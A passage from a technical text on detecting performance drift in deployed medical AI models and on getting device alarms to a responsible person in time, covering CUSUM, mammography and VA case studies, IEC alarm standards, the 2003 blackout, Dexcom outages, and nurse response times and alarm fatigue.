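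Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that CUSUM achieves the shortest possible worst-case expected delay as false alarms become very rare, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of his work. At realistic false-alarm rates, the formula is only a rough guide. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives the time between false alarms only up to a constant factor, and in the scan example that factor is large. A threshold of 9.21 would produce far fewer than one false alarm per 10,000 cases, so the hospital could lower it to about 5 and still meet the rate it accepts. At the lower threshold, a more exact approximation gives an average delay of about 200 cases for the rise to 10% and about 1,600 for the rise to 6%.

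All these delays are averages. Lorden's "worst case" assumes that the change comes at the least favourable moment, after the least favourable results, but it still averages over what happens afterwards. With a threshold of 9.21, detection would take more than about 15 days roughly one time in ten. The delay has no guaranteed maximum, because the model could happen to get a long run of cases right, so the hospital can promise only a probability of detecting a slow decline within a given number of days.

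The calculation also assumes that cases are independent and that the error rate jumps all at once. If the rate rises gradually over three months, the early cases provide almost no evidence of the change, and the alarm comes later.

### The wait for confirmed diagnoses

The score can't include a case until somebody knows the right answer. If a diagnosis takes 30 days to confirm, the alarm in the scan example comes on about day 39 instead of day 9. By then the model has read 1,950 scans since the change and got about 195 wrong, roughly 100 more than it would have before. No detector can shorten the 30-day wait, because the first confirmed diagnosis from after the change doesn't exist until day 30.

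Missing labels add further delay. If the hospital confirms only one case in five, it gets 10 labels a day instead of 50. It then needs 45 days to collect 450, and the alarm sounds around day 75.

The child's insulin pump has the opposite problem. Its labels arrive fast, because the next morning's readings show whether the child's glucose stayed in range overnight, but one child supplies only one result per night. If bad nights rise from 5% to 10% as the child enters puberty, detecting the change would take 450 nights, or about 15 months. The manufacturer could collect 450 results in one night by pooling data from thousands of children, but if only a few of them are entering puberty, the pooled average will hardly change. Keeping separate scores by age group would work better.

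### A new scanner and a new threshold

In a documented case from the UK's breast screening programme, drift appeared as soon as an AI system moved beyond its test data. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, first tested Google's mammogram-reading system on past scans from 115,973 women. The system would have recalled 6.3% of women scanned on an older model of scanner for further tests, but 10.9% of those scanned on a newer model by the same maker. The two groups of women may also have differed, so the scanner may not explain the whole gap.

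The team then ran the system at 12 London sites, where it read 9,266 new cases without affecting anyone's care. They had set its recall threshold using scans from around 2016, and the trial began in late 2023. After about two weeks, they compared the system's recall rates with those of the first human reader and adjusted the threshold.

| | AI recall rate | First human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% |
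| Service 1, adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, original threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 2, adjusted threshold | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The system still ranked scans by suspicion about as well as before, but at the old threshold it recalled too many women. Even after the adjustment, its recall rate at the second service was 5.3 percentage points above the human reader's, while the target was at most two points above.

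Kelly and colleagues used the recall rate because outcomes were not yet available. In their test on past scans, they had followed women for 39 months to include cancers that appeared between screenings or at the next one. The recall rate needs no follow-up, but it is nearly useless for detecting missed cancers. Screening found cancer in only 0.8% of the women in the trial, so even if the AI had missed all of those cancers, its recall rate would have fallen by less than one percentage point. That would be hard to notice among the large week-to-week swings that Kelly and colleagues report.

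Similar surprises may be common elsewhere. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered most of the UK programme's machines (498) and found a range of image-processing versions and settings. It did not measure how these differences affect AI.

### Stable accuracy, less useful warnings

The US Veterans Health Administration scores millions of patients on their risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated these scores for 2016 to 2020 and compared them with patients' outcomes, using 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans. Among patients with scores in the top tenth, the share who were hospitalized or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. By 2020, there were about 18,300 more false positives a year. Most of the decline came after 2018, during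 the pandemic.

Overall accuracy was 89.9% in both the first year and the last, because most patients are low-risk and the algorithm kept classifying them correctly. Someone who monitored only overall accuracy would therefore have noticed nothing.

The algorithm had barely become worse at finding high-risk patients. In both the first and last years, it flagged about 48% of those who went into hospital or died. But the proportion of all patients with these outcomes fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, and that alone accounts for nearly all of the drop from 18.3% to 14.3% among flagged patients. Whatever the cause, more of the patients on the list staff used didn't need the extra attention.

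*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* reports a similar result for a model that predicts hospital admissions from emergency departments. Over six years, the model ranked patients by risk about as well as it had in training, scoring 0.875 against 0.860 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But its average daily error in predicting the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42. The 0.04 makes the model look more accurate than it was, because it comes from the data used to build the model. Still, a hospital that uses such a model to plan beds should monitor the bed error.

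### Methods for scarce or missing labels

Newer methods try to make better use of a few labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to guess the right answers for unlabelled cases, then uses the labelled cases to correct for that model's mistakes. Suppose the guesses imply that the deployed model has an error rate of 8% on the unlabelled cases and 6% on the labelled ones, where the true rate is 9%. The guesses understate the error rate on the labelled cases by three points, so the corrected estimate for the unlabelled cases is 11%. The correction works on average however bad the second model is, although a better one gives earlier alarms.

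In an image-recognition test with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images per step, the true error passed the permitted limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about 800 for a method that used only the labels. A method that used no labels never raised an alarm. The new method cut the delay by about a fifth, which is useful but modest. The guarantee covers only false alarms, and the experiments allowed up to a 25% chance of one over the whole run.

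The method also monitors the average error since deployment, so it is slow to detect a decline after a long good period. If a model's error rate is 5% for 300 days and then rises to 10%, the average takes another 75 days to reach 6%, even if every case has a label. CUSUM avoids this problem because it resets.

Scarce labels are easier to deal with than late ones. Zhang and colleagues assume that at least one label arrives at each step, from a random sample of current cases. If labels arrive 90 days late, the correction is also 90 days late. If doctors confirm only the cases that the AI flags, the sample isn't random, and the estimate leaves out errors in the unflagged cases.

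Other methods use no labels. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that creates many slightly different versions of a model's final layer and measures how often their answers differ from the model's own. It raises an alarm if they differ much more often on a batch of new patients than on familiar ones. The monitor is meant to ignore input changes that don't make the model less accurate.

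The model used hospital records to predict which patients would die within 14 days. Its accuracy hardly changed over several years, and the monitor gave few false alarms. When the team trained the model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on data with a growing share of patients from other age groups, accuracy dropped and the monitor detected the drop. Results on small batches were erratic. In a heart-disease dataset with a known decline, the monitor detected the decline 38% of the time with batches of ten patients, 25% with 20, and 69% with 50.

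The mathematical proof behind the method assumes that the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same, so it covers the new students in the pneumonia example but not the new treatment.

The whole field has little evidence from real use. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review by Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), found 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool. Only nine tested it in a live system, and 45 reported no formal evaluation.

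### Who should receive the alert

A bedside nurse usually can't act on an alert that a model is slowly losing accuracy. The nurse has no authority to change the model's threshold, and knowing that errors have doubled doesn't help identify which patient's result is wrong. Sending the alert to every nurse on the ward would mostly train them to ignore alerts.

A named owner of the model in the hospital should be responsible for this kind of fault, with the ability to investigate the cause and the authority to restrict the model or switch it off. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that clinical data stewards or a model governance committee review the alerts periodically. A committee alone is too slow, because one that meets monthly can add a month to a delay that already includes the wait for diagnoses. The owner should be able to act between meetings and have a deputy for holidays.

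Kolla and colleagues want hospitals to alert users too, in real time, when a decline is likely to harm care. Users need an instruction they can follow, such as to read all scans from the new scanner without the AI until further notice. For the child's pump, the alert should go to the manufacturer and the diabetes clinic, which can compare many children and change the settings. The clinic needs to tell the parent what to do that night, such as switching the pump to its fixed schedule.

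## Getting the alarm to the responsible person

When a monitor flags a fault, the device must alert someone who can act on it. The software in the child's pump has one minute, from 02:10 to 02:11, to set the alarm's priority, choose a sound and a message, and send them through several pieces of equipment to a phone in another room. A badly designed alarm may wake the parent without making clear what to do. If the alarm never arrives, the parent has no sign that anything is wrong.

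### Setting the priority

IEC 60601-1-8, the medical alarm standard, sorts alarms into three priorities. An amendment to the standard (IEC, 2020) links each priority to what should happen to the recipient's current work.

| Priority | Response needed | Current work | Example from the pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Immediate | Interrupt it | The monitor has flagged doses several times too large |
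| Medium | Prompt | Rearrange it | Insulin has stopped, and the child can safely go without it for three hours |
| Low | Awareness, perhaps action later | Plan future work around it | The network crashed once, restarted and passed its self-tests |

The IEC gives a notice that a battery will need replacing in a day as an example of an advisory rather than an alarm. An advisory provides useful context but does not serve to control a risk.

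Manufacturers assign priorities through a risk analysis of how serious the harm could be if nobody responds and how soon it could begin. IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), the consolidated edition of the standard, does not assign a priority to any particular condition or specify which devices need alarms. Two pump makers could therefore give the same fault different priorities and both comply. The amendment offers a way to check a priority by asking whether a panel of experts would agree that someone has to act within the time it implies. By this test, a low priority is wrong if the child needs help within minutes.

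AI components make it harder to choose an alarm's priority, because a monitor may detect that a dose is suspicious without showing how dangerous it is. The cautious rule is to set the priority by the worst outcome that fits the evidence, but if the monitor is often wrong, this causes many false high-priority alarms at night. It is better for the pump to reduce the danger before it raises the alarm. On a weak suspicion, it could immediately return to its fixed insulin schedule. If it has delivered little excess insulin by then, the remaining risk is small and a medium priority may be enough.

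### Sound and light

Alarms must sound more urgent as their priority rises from low to medium to high. In the standard's conventional tones, high-priority pulses are shorter (75 to 200 milliseconds) than medium- and low-priority pulses (125 to 250 milliseconds). Each tone needs at least four frequency peaks between 150 and 4,000 hertz, so background noise or a listener's partial hearing loss is unlikely to hide all of them.

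Manufacturers can also use auditory icons, IEC's term for sounds that suggest the kind of problem by mimicking something real. They can use synthesised speech too, if they validate it, for example in usability tests. Speech might suit a parent better than a nurse, since the parent rarely hears these alarms and hasn't been taught what the tones mean.

The manufacturer must publish how loud its high- and medium-priority alarms are. For a small device, the loudness is measured one metre away, but the parent may be eight metres away behind a closed door. In open air, sound loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so an alarm of 65 decibels at one metre falls to about 47 at eight. If the door removes another 20, the alarm reaches the parent at 27 decibels, hardly louder than a quiet bedroom. These figures are illustrative and don't account for muffling by the blanket on top of the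 pump. The pump's buzzer could alert a nurse at the bedside, but the parent needs an alarm that sounds in the parent's room.

Alarm lights commonly flash red for high priority and yellow for medium. A light is unlikely to wake anyone, but it shows a half-awake parent which of several devices raised the alarm. The IEC warns manufacturers to make sure people can't confuse an alarm light with one that only gives information.

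### Saying what failed and what to do

Under the amendment, every device that sounds a distributed alarm must identify where the alarm came from. It should also indicate the urgency, the type of cause, and the patient, equipment or location. That may be enough for a nurse, who knows the equipment. A parent also needs to know what to do next and whether insulin is on or off, since clearing the alarm on the MiniMed 780G, for example, left the insulin off.

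An alarm about an AI fault should tell the recipient what to do, not only what the monitor measured. The messages below are illustrative, and a clinician would need to approve the instructions.

| Detected problem | Unhelpful message | Better message |
|---|---|---|
| Doses far too large | Dosing model anomaly | The pump may have given too much insulin. Insulin is now OFF. Give sugar, then do a finger-prick test. |
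| Network has stopped | Error 47 | Automatic dosing has stopped. Insulin continues on the fixed schedule. Check the pump's screen. |
| Sensor readings look wrong | Input out of distribution | Glucose readings may be wrong. Do not rely on them. Do a finger-prick test now. |

The word "may" matters because the monitor can be mistaken. For the same reason, the instruction should do little harm if the alarm is false. A child with normal glucose who gets some unneeded sugar will have a high reading for a while, a much smaller problem than an untreated overdose. An instruction to inject something would need much stronger evidence.

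### Latching and silencing

A latching alarm keeps sounding after its cause has gone, while a non-latching one stops by itself. Suppose the network sets excessive doses at 02:00, 02:05 and 02:10, then returns to normal at 02:15. A non-latching alarm would stop at 02:15, but the pump's time budget assumes the parent wakes at 02:16. The parent might sleep on, even though the extra insulin has only just begun to act.

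The alarm should therefore latch whenever the harm can outlast the fault, but latching makes less sense if the harm ends with the fault. When a sensor loses contact for a minute and reconnects, a latched alarm would wake the parent for a problem that no longer exists. The pump could record the gap instead.

People also need a way to silence an alarm. In the standard, "acknowledging" an alarm stops its sound until the condition ends or, in the timed version, until a set period has passed. This affects only already active alarms, so a new alarm will still sound.

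The timed version is the safer choice for the child's pump, and the time budget determines how long the silence can last. Suppose the parent wakes at 02:16, silences the phone and falls asleep again. The parent must know about the fault by 02:30 and may need five minutes to wake, so the phone must ring again by 02:25, which limits the silence to nine minutes.

Silencing an alarm's sound is also different from pausing the alarm. When someone pauses an alarm or turns it off, the amendment allows the device to stop processing the signals the alarm depends on. A device that does this can't detect the condition or record that it happened. A parent who wants five minutes of quiet should not lose monitoring as well, so the pump needs separate controls for silencing and pausing, with labels that a tired person can understand.

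### Passing the alarm to a second person

The parent may miss the alarm because they are in the shower, out of range or too deeply asleep. IEC's *Application of risk management for IT-networks incorporating medical devices* (2014) describes how a hospital system handles this. The device that detects the problem sends the alarm to an integrator, software that routes alarms. The integrator forwards it to a communicator, such as a nurse's handset, and waits for an answer.

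In IEC's worked example, a blood oxygen monitor detects a low level. The alarm goes to nurse A, who declines responsibility. The integrator redirects it to nurse B, who accepts, and the bedside device pauses its sound. Nurse B then increases the patient's oxygen, and the alarm condition ends. IEC calls the transfer to another person "redirection". It reserves "escalation" for raising an alarm's priority or making it sound more urgent, although in everyday use "escalation" also includes redirection.

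A sleeping parent won't decline anything. The 2020 amendment therefore has a third state, "responsibility undefined", which begins automatically when nobody accepts or declines within a set time. Choosing that time takes some care. Suppose the second person is a neighbour who lives ten minutes away, and every step takes as long as the budget allows:

| Step | Minutes | Latest finish |
|---|---|---|
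| The parent's phone starts ringing | – | 02:11 |
| The system waits for the parent to accept | 4 | 02:15 |
| The neighbour wakes | 5 | 02:20 |
| The neighbour reaches the house | 10 | 02:30 |
| The neighbour stops the pump and gives sugar | 15 | 02:45 |
| The sugar takes effect | 15 | 03:00 |

The system can wait no more than four minutes before calling the neighbour, but the parent may need five to wake, so the neighbour's phone will sometimes ring when the parent was about to answer. The system can cancel the call once the parent accepts the alarm, but by then the neighbour is awake. A second adult in the same house avoids this problem, because without the ten-minute journey the system could wait up to 14 minutes.

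A "can't help" button is useful for the same reason. If the neighbour is away for the weekend and presses it, the alarm can go to the next person immediately instead of waiting for a timer. When somebody accepts the alarm, they have taken responsibility, but the child may not have had any sugar yet, so the alarm needs to return if the pump still detects no action after a few minutes.

### Systems that may and may not be relied on

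An alarm that passes through several pieces of equipment can be lost between any two of them. The standard therefore distinguishes two kinds of system that look much the same to a user.

A distributed alarm system delivers alarms "with technical confirmation", which means each element must confirm or guarantee that the alarm reached the next one. If communication fails, the system must raise a technical alarm (an alarm about the equipment) at every relevant communicator. Under the amendment, the device should also revert to a safe mode, for instance by sounding its own alarm more loudly or using a second route.

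A distributed information system about alarm conditions reports alarms but doesn't guarantee that the reports arrive. It is meant for someone who already knows about the alarm from another source. If one of its remote communicators can't meet the rules for failed communication, the manufacturer must mark that communicator with a warning not to rely on it for alarms. IEC's example is a one-way pager, which can't confirm that it received a message.

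This distinction became part of the standard gradually. The original 2006 definition of a distributed alarm system did not mention confirmed delivery. IEC added technical confirmation in its 2014 guidance and gave information systems their own name. The 2020 amendment put both definitions into the standard. It also defined each kind of system as "more than one item of equipment" within a medical electrical system, where the guidance had referred to medical devices, and the new wording fits a home where one of the items is an ordinary phone.

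In the invented household, the parent learns about a fault only through the phone. The link to it must therefore qualify as a distributed alarm system that can also receive the parent's answer. If it is only an information system, nobody may count the parent's response as a protection, and the time budget no longer works.

Even the stronger definition requires confirmation only from one element to the next, so a server can confirm receiving an alarm and then freeze before passing it on.

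The manufacturer also has to state a distributed system's maximum delay and test it under the heaviest load of normal use. The standard sets no upper limit on this delay or on the others it covers. A crisis on the server may also produce far more traffic than normal use.

### When the alarm path fails

The three failures below concern alarm paths, and none began with a neural network's mistake. They are relevant because an alarm about a neural network depends on the same kinds of software, servers and speakers, and fails when they do.

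On 14 August 2003, a power cut hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. It began in Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy did not know that its alarms had stopped working, according to the *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The control room receives its last valid alarm, and the alarm software stalls soon afterwards |
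| 14:41 | The main server running the alarm software fails, and a backup takes over |
| 14:54 | The backup fails too |
| 15:05 | The first of three major power lines touches a tree and shuts down |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server, but the alarm software is still frozen |
| 15:32 | The second line shuts down |
| 15:41 | The third line shuts down |
| 15:42 | A control-room operator tells the computer staff that the alarms aren't working |

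The alarm software got stuck on one event while new data piled up behind it. Most of the control system kept collecting accurate measurements and sending them to neighbouring utilities. So the operators saw working screens and no alarms, and assumed nothing was wrong. When a neighbouring company called at 14:32 about a line that had briefly shut off, the operators had no alarm for it and dismissed the report.

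The backup server did not help because the program was still stalled when it moved there. Each server failure automatically paged an engineer, but the computer staff didn't tell the control room. After the restart, the staff's diagnostics showed every process running. The staff did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving, so the fault went unnoticed for another 34 minutes.

NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Council, listed the lack of any alarm-failure detection among the causes of the blackout. It noted that on a typical day the operators would have expected scores of routine alarms in the time it took them to become suspicious. NERC did not accept "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation, because people had chosen to run the system without checking the processor. The alarm failure alone was not enough to cause the blackout. FirstEnergy had also let trees grow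 too close to its lines, and NERC concluded that removing any one of the causes could have prevented the blackout.

Dexcom's Follow service, which sends readings and alerts from the company's glucose monitors to the phones of parents and other carers, stopped late on Friday 29 November 2019, during the Thanksgiving weekend. In *Parents of Children With Diabetes Are Furious Following the Blackout*, Mukherjee (2019) quotes a parent who woke at 6 a.m. without having received a single "no data" notification, though the child had gone unattended since 1 a.m.

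Dexcom posted one of its first updates on Facebook at 8:03 a.m. Pacific time on Saturday. The company blamed a server overload, caused by an unexpected problem that had created a huge backlog. By Monday, the service was still not fully restored, but there were no reports of devastating health effects. MedTech Dive reported that full service did not return until the middle of the week, and that users criticised Dexcom for not sending an in-app alert, an email or a text message.

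The glucose monitors kept working for the people wearing them. Dexcom told users in its user agreement to rely on the device itself whenever the data service was unavailable. In the standard's terms, that describes an information system, but many parents had been using the service as an alarm system. One father, who also worked for a foundation behind a rival open-source service, called Follow a "side dish" that families had treated as the main course. Their reliance on it is understandable, because a sleeping child can't use the device directly.

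Some people get their glucose alerts from a handheld Dexcom receiver instead of a phone. In May 2025, Dexcom began recalling receivers whose speakers could fail because defective foam or an assembly error let them lose contact with the circuit board. The recall affected more than 700,000 receivers worldwide (MedTech Dive, 2025). Vibration and on-screen alerts still worked, but they are easy to miss from a bed across the room.

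Dexcom had received 112 complaints and 56 reports of severe events such as seizures and loss of consciousness. It said everyone had recovered. The company's incidence rate of 0.015% appears to be a rate of complaints, since it is close to 112 divided by 700,000. The share of broken speakers could be much higher, because an owner may not notice one until an alert should have sounded.

FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitor Receiver Recall* tells users to test the speaker every time they charge the receiver, but adds that a speaker that beeps "may still fail without warning in the future". If someone charges the receiver every two days, a speaker that fails just after a test could stay silent for two nights.

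### Phone settings

A phone can fail as an alarm without any defect. FDA (2025), in a warning dated 5 February, lists the ordinary changes that can block a diabetes alert or make it too quiet:

- The user denies the app permission to send notifications, or turns on a "do not disturb" or focus mode.
- The phone puts the app into "deep sleep" because nobody has opened it for a while.
- Wireless earphones or a car's audio system change the volume or prevent the alert from arriving.
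- The phone installs an operating-system update that the medical app doesn't support.

The warning covers insulin pumps and automated dosing systems as well as glucose monitors. The FDA advises users to turn off automatic updates until the manufacturer confirms that the app works with the new version. It also recommends checking the alert settings at least once a month and after every update or new accessory.

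This is sensible advice, but a monthly check can leave a fault hidden for a month. A parent who turns on a focus mode for a 3 p.m. meeting may well forget about it by bedtime. An app can read many of these settings, so the pump's app could check them every evening and not show night monitoring as on until the parent has fixed any problem. It can't check everything, though, and may register earphones left connected in a drawer as a working speaker.

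### The receiving end must notice silence

In both the blackout and the Dexcom outage, people assumed that no alerts meant no problems. To prevent this, the parent's phone has to generate its own alarm when the heartbeats described earlier stop arriving from the pump. If the phone relies on a server to send a "no data" message, the failure that stops the alerts can stop that message too.

The heartbeat also has to pass through the alarm software. FirstEnergy's system kept sending measurements to its neighbours while its alarms were frozen, so a heartbeat from another part of the system would have looked fine. A test alarm is better because it follows the same route as a real one. The pump's monitor creates it, and the phone's app records it silently. The system should send one after every restart, because a list of running processes misled FirstEnergy's staff after they restarted theirs.

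Notice that an alarm system has failed must go to the person who relies on its alarms. FirstEnergy's pages went to the computer staff, who could repair a server but were not watching the power lines. If the manufacturer's server fails at night, both its engineers and the parent who relies on the alarms need to know.

This rule does not delay alarms that get through. If the path has failed, the delay is the time the phone waits before it treats silence as a failure. With a two-minute wait, the phone rings at 02:12 if the path breaks at 02:10, whereas a normal alarm would ring at 02:11. The drawback is more false alarms from network dropouts. If the pump has automatically stopped dosing and can still sound its buzzer, the phone could reasonably wait longer.

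### Delivery must be acknowledged end to end

The pump should treat an alarm as delivered only when the parent's phone confirms that it has started to make a sound. A confirmation from the server isn't enough, for the reason given earlier. If the pump sends the alarm up to three times and waits ten seconds for the phone's confirmation each time, it can detect within 30 seconds that the path isn't working and try another.

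Sometimes the alarm arrives but the confirmation gets lost. The pump then sends the alarm again, so the phone gets it twice. If each alarm has its own number, the phone can recognise the repeat and confirm it without restarting a sound that the parent has already silenced.

Acknowledgement adds no delay when the first attempt succeeds, because the phone is already ringing while its confirmation travels back, but it adds 30 seconds when all three attempts fail. The parent's tap on the screen separately confirms that someone is awake, and the timer for calling a second person depends on that tap.

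### The device must test its own speaker

A device can test its speaker far more often than its owner will. One method is to send a current too weak to make an audible sound through the speaker and check that the circuit is complete. This would probably catch a speaker that has lost contact with the circuit board, as in the recalled receivers. It wouldn't catch one blocked with dirt or buried under a pillow. Detecting those problems requires a microphone that picks up the device's own sound.

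Testing the speaker every hour cuts the longest time a failure can go unnoticed from two days to one hour. The tests don't delay the alarm because they run beforehand. A speaker could still fail between the last test and the alarm, so the device can listen while the alarm sounds and switch to another device if it detects no sound after five seconds. The first device should also vibrate and flash as soon as the alarm starts, since there is no reason to wait.

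Self-tests can also produce false results, as the Tandem Mobi's check of its vibration motor did. If the speaker test fails, the pump should therefore keep its working parts running, use its remaining signals, and tell the parent.

### The second path must not share the first path's weak points

A backup helps only if the failure leaves it running. FirstEnergy's second server took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. Dexcom's status page entry *Cloudflare, GCP IAM outage* (2025) lists all three servers of the Follow app as affected on 12 June 2025. Its title names two outside companies, Cloudflare and Google Cloud. Full service returned 2 hours and 17 minutes after the first notice.

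During the 2019 outage, some families had a second service running alongside Dexcom's. That protects them if one company's server fails, but both apps may run on the same phone, and would then stop if the phone failed. A cheap alternative for the child's pump is an ordinary baby monitor placed next to the child to pick up the pump's buzzer. The table compares what each path needs to work, assuming the baby monitor has its own radio link and battery.

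| Needed for the alarm to arrive | Pump's app | Second company's app, same phone | Baby monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump manufacturer's server | Yes | No | No |
| Home internet | Yes | Yes | No |
| Phone's battery and settings | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pump's own buzzer | No | No | Yes |
| Pump's battery | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second app shares three of the first app's weak points, while the baby monitor shares only one, the pump's battery. The phone's silence alarm covers a dead battery, because the pump then stops sending heartbeat signals.

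Suppose each of two alarm paths fails on one night in 100. If their failures are independent, both fail on one night in 10,000. But if half of each path's failures come from something they share, such as the phone's settings, both fail on about one night in 200, so adding the second path only roughly halves the risk.

A second path adds no delay if it always runs alongside the first, as the baby monitor does. But the parent may then get every alarm twice, including false ones. If the pump uses the second path only when the first has failed, the parent gets one alarm, but it comes later.

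### What the rules cost in time

All times in this table are illustrative.

| Rule | Delay if the path works | Delay if it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| The phone raises an alarm when messages stop | None | Up to 2 minutes |
| The phone confirms that it is sounding the alarm | None | 30 seconds before the pump tries another path |
| The device listens to its own speaker | None | 5 seconds before it switches to another signal |
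| A second path takes over when the first fails | None | 10 seconds for the new message to arrive |

If the server fails at 02:10, the pump takes 40 seconds to send its alarm three times, get no confirmation and switch to the second path. If the second device's speaker is also broken, detecting that takes another five seconds. The total is still within the one minute budgeted for delivery.

A pump that fails completely can't switch to anything, so only the phone can raise the alarm. With a two-minute wait, the phone does so one minute later than the budget allows. The manufacturer could take that minute from the 14-minute margin, or it could shorten the phone's wait to one minute, though brief network dropouts would then wake the parent more often.

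## Making sure the person responds in time

The parent's phone can confirm that it is ringing, but not that the parent will get up. The pump's time budget allows five minutes for waking, then 15 for stopping the pump and giving sugar. Both figures are invented, and a manufacturer would have to replace them with measurements of real people. A guarantee depends on the slowest responses, which statisticians call the tail of the distribution, rather than on the average. Suppose nine parents in ten answer within two minutes and the tenth takes half an hour. The average is under five minutes, but the tenth parent's child is still in danger.

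### How long nurses take

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours at a children's hospital between August 2012 and July 2013 for *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*. For potentially critical alarms that began when no clinician was in the room, they timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through a window or door. The median was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on an ordinary ward. A quarter of the alarms went unanswered for more than 14 minutes in intensive care and more than 22 minutes on the ward.

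The team then grouped the alarms by how many nonactionable alarms (those that called for no treatment or consultation) the same patient had produced in the previous two hours. The table shows how many minutes passed before nurses had answered a given share of alarms.

| Unit and recent nonactionable alarms | 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 0–29 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 18.6 | 25.1 |
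| Intensive care, 30–79 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 22.5 | 26.0 |
| Intensive care, 80 or more | 16.0 | 28.4 | 32.0 | 33.1 |
| Ward, 0–29 | 9.8 | 17.8 | 25.0 | 28.9 |
| Ward, 30–79 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 44.6 | 63.2 |
| Ward, 80 or more | 8.3 | 57.6 | 63.8 | 69.5 |

On the ward, the time within which nurses answered three-quarters of alarms was more than three times as long after 80 or more nonactionable alarms as after fewer than 30. The median response time was shorter, so a hospital that tracked only the median would conclude that the extra alarms did no harm.

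The slowest figures rest on very few cases, since 5% of the 58 alarms in the last row is about three. The team also left out 108 alarms that the nurse had not yet responded to when filming ended, and these may include some of the longest waits. The team filmed only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m., and four nurses said they had responded faster because of the cameras. But the team sought out patients with many alarms, so nurses may respond faster to typical patients.

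The parent in the example has 19 minutes to respond, from the first ring at 02:11 to the deadline at 02:30. Even in the ward group with the fewest nonactionable alarms, between 10% and 25% of responses would have taken longer than that. A parent has only one child to watch but is asleep, so the manufacturer can't rely on the ward figures and has to test in homes.

Published response times can also leave out the slow responses. Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, filmed the rooms of ten newborns in a Dutch intensive care unit for 2,369 hours. When a critical alarm began with the nurse outside, the nurse came in within 90 seconds 26% of the time. The median response time of 55 seconds covers only that 26%. The other 74% weren't necessarily neglected, because nurses carried handheld devices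 that showed the alarms, and half of the low-oxygen alarms ended by themselves within ten seconds.

### Alarm fatigue

People who hear too many alarms that need no action start to ignore alarms or respond slowly, which hospital staff call alarm fatigue. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm for 461 adults in intensive care over 31 days. Each bed averaged 187 audible alarms per day, or about one every eight minutes. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and found that 88.8% were false. One patient produced 45% of the alarms they checked, but even if all of that patient's alarms were false, so were about 80% of the rest.

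Better detectors would solve only part of the problem, because many accurate alarms need no response. In the intensive care unit that Bonafide and colleagues filmed, 76% of the monitors' clinical alarms correctly described the patient's condition, but only 13% needed any action, and on the ward only 1% did. Unadjusted settings cause some of these unnecessary alarms. One patient studied by Drew and colleagues had a persistent irregular heartbeat and set off 211 alarms an hour for six days, counting silent text alarms, because the nurse had left the default limits in place.

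Slow responses may also reflect good judgement. Bonafide's team later filmed 100 children at the same hospital. Only 50 of 11,745 alarms needed action, and the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes (Healio, *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition*, 2017). But nurses answered the alarms that needed action in under a minute on average (Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*). The hospital takes this as a sign that the nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would matter.

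Fifty alarms are not many, and the skill may not carry over to AI faults. A nurse can judge a heart alarm by the patient's condition and by what the same monitor did an hour ago. In the pump example, the excess insulin doesn't start to act until 20 minutes after the fault. A parent who checks at 02:16 will find a child who looks well and has normal glucose, and may reasonably decide that the alarm was false.

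Training improves responses to alarms a little. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that intensive care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before a manual was introduced and 46.9% afterwards. An effective response meant finding the cause and either dealing with it or telling a doctor. After the training, nurses still failed to respond effectively to more than half of the alarms, for example by silencing them, ignoring them or responding late.

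### Why most alarms from a good monitor can be false

Suppose one hour in 1,000 contains a fault. The monitor catches 99% of faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of fault-free hours. In 100,000 hours, there are 100 hours with a fault, and the monitor raises an alarm in 99 of them. It also raises one in 999 of the 99,900 fault-free hours. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, or about 9%. In general, if *p* is the share of hours with a fault, *s* the share of faults caught and *f* the false-alarm rate:

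*share of alarms that are real = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))*

The figure is low because faults are rare. If engineers test the same monitor in a laboratory and inject a fault in one hour out of ten, 92% of its alarms will be real, so they will come to trust a monitor that parents using it at home will not.

A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more faults. The next table adds an assumption about how often parents respond in time. All its figures are illustrative.

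| Threshold | Faults caught, out of 100 | False alarms in 100,000 hours | Alarms that are real | Alarms answered in time | Faults caught and answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 99 | 999 | 9% | 50% | 50 |
| Medium | 90 | 100 | 47% | 80% | 72 |
| Strict | 60 | 10 | 86% | 95% | 57 |

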